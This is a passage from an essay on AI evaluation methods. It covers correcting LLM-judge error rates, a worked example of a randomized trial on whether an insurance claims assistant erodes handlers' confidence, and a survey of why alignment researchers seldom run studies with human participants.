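If sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the judge is hardly better than guessing and the formula's denominator is close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate then becomes unstable. The formula also can't correct for a judge that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which an LLM judge reported no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23.

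Researchers who count replies must also measure the judge's errors per reply, not per conversation. The judge may make different mistakes with different models, and the revised assistant phrases things differently, so the researchers label replies from both versions by hand.

### The trial, and what would refute the mechanism

The trial takes place at insurers that haven't yet introduced the assistant, which avoids METR's problem of people refusing to work without AI. The researchers randomly assign 900 handlers to work for eight weeks with no assistant, the ordinary version or the revised one. With 300 people in each group, they have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fairly small effect of 0.3 standard deviations, even under the strict threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new causal claims. A result meets that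 threshold only if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme in fewer than 1 in 200 trials.

The researchers keep the same underlying model throughout and record whether anyone in the group without the assistant uses another chatbot. Handlers can still choose how often to use the assistant, as people in the Fang trial chose how much extra time to spend chatting. The main comparison is therefore between the groups as assigned, including people who ignored the assistant they were given.

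They also publish in advance which results would prove them wrong. If handlers with the revised version lose as much confidence as those with the ordinary one, replacing people's reasons isn't the cause, though the assistant might still weaken confidence in some other way. The researchers will give up that broader claim too if handlers with the ordinary version lose no more confidence than handlers with no assistant, as long as the estimate is precise enough to rule out a drop worth caring about. They can't explain away a failed prediction by saying the instruction didn't work, because the model test has already shown that it changes the replies.

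| Group | Average confidence, before | After | Correct decisions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 70 | 71 | 78% | 79% |
| Ordinary version | 70 | 63 | 78% | 79% |
| Revised version | 70 | 70 | 78% | 80% |

The results still support the mechanism. Handlers who used the ordinary version became less confident without becoming less accurate, and those who used the revised version hardly changed. The handlers already underestimated their accuracy before the trial, so the ordinary version made their self-assessment worse. If they had started out overconfident, at 90 per cent sure, the same drop would have improved it.

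Flattery could still explain why the revised version did better. To check this, the researchers look separately at the claims people got wrong. If the revised version had made people more confident in their decisions on those claims, it would have been reassuring people who needed correcting.

Finally, they interview 30 handlers. They pick those whose confidence fell most, some who used the ordinary version without losing confidence, and a few from the other groups. Several handlers with each version mention that supervisors now ask "What did the assistant say?" before hearing what the handler thinks. The researchers had no code for this because it happens outside the chat. The supervisors' question doesn't easily explain the difference between the two versions, since handlers with both versions were asked it. But it could matter more after a year than after eight weeks, and a follow-up study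 would have to observe the supervisors too.

### Why few alignment researchers work this way

Most researchers who study AI safety and ethics seem to want to do more research with people than they currently do. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 of them and interviewed 17. In every discipline, respondents rated their desire to use such methods higher than their actual use. This is limited evidence of demand, since people tend to overstate their willingness to do things they consider worthy.

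Sociotechnical researchers, who study AI with the tools of fields such as psychology and human-computer interaction, valued methods involving people more than technical researchers did. Participants rated the usefulness of several ways to address four risks on a five-point scale. For biased decisions by AI, a serious risk that is already present, the survey's statistical model implies that sociotechnical researchers rated methods involving people 0.74 points above other methods, compared with 0.42 points for technical researchers. For human extinction, the implied difference was 0.41 points among sociotechnical researchers and 0.09 among technical researchers.

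The main barriers were practical. On a scale from 0 to 4, lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, and lack of participants 1.8. Doubts about whether human studies are robust or useful averaged only 1.2, and technical researchers did not have stronger doubts than sociotechnical researchers.

The interviewees volunteered, and Bo and colleagues think most were already sympathetic to research with people, so the strongest sceptics are probably missing. The survey has a similar weakness because its organisers recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, and only seven of the 93 respondents worked in industry.

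### The sceptics' case

Cost is a serious objection. One interviewee had to abandon a study of people using AI, estimated to cost $300,000, after losing a grant. Another estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000. These are extremes, and two dozen interviews cost far less than a trial. A team can also limit its spending by working in stages. If the claims handlers' stories had suggested no mechanism, or the two versions of the assistant had behaved alike, the researchers could have stopped before paying for 900 participants.

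Human studies are also slow, and one technical researcher pointed out that developers update models too often to test each version on people. A developer can instead run the multi-turn test on every new version and save the trial for major changes. The link between the test and people's confidence might weaken as models and users change, so the trial would need repeating occasionally. The trial would still be too slow to inform a release decision that has to be made this week.

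Some sceptics object to the quality of existing work. A policy manager called trials of human-AI interaction "really methodologically poorly designed and not controlled", and a technical researcher suspected that qualitative evidence was easier to manipulate than numbers. Researchers do choose which quotations to print. They can reduce this problem by publishing the codebook and stating in advance what evidence would refute their claims, but these steps don't make up for poor study design.

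Skipping research with people also causes problems. Bo and colleagues give the example of explainable AI, where researchers developed ways to show users the reasons for a model's output, assuming this would help them make better decisions. Later experiments found that explanations could make people rely on AI too much and make worse decisions. Wallach and colleagues tell researchers who say they have no time for social scientists that anyone can use their framework alone. They add that consulting others is probably wise when the stakes are high, especially while defining a concept and checking the result.

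Requiring every safety paper to include human participants could encourage the "human-washing" that Bo and colleagues warn about, where researchers superficially include people in a study to make it look valid. An insurer would be human-washing if it interviewed five friendly claims handlers after finishing its AI assistant and quoted two of them in the launch announcement. Bo and colleagues want funders to budget for the higher costs of human studies, and technical researchers to learn enough about the methods to judge them, but they don't think every researcher should run such studies. Funders could also ask applicants which interview findings would make them change their benchmark, and turn down those who can't name any.
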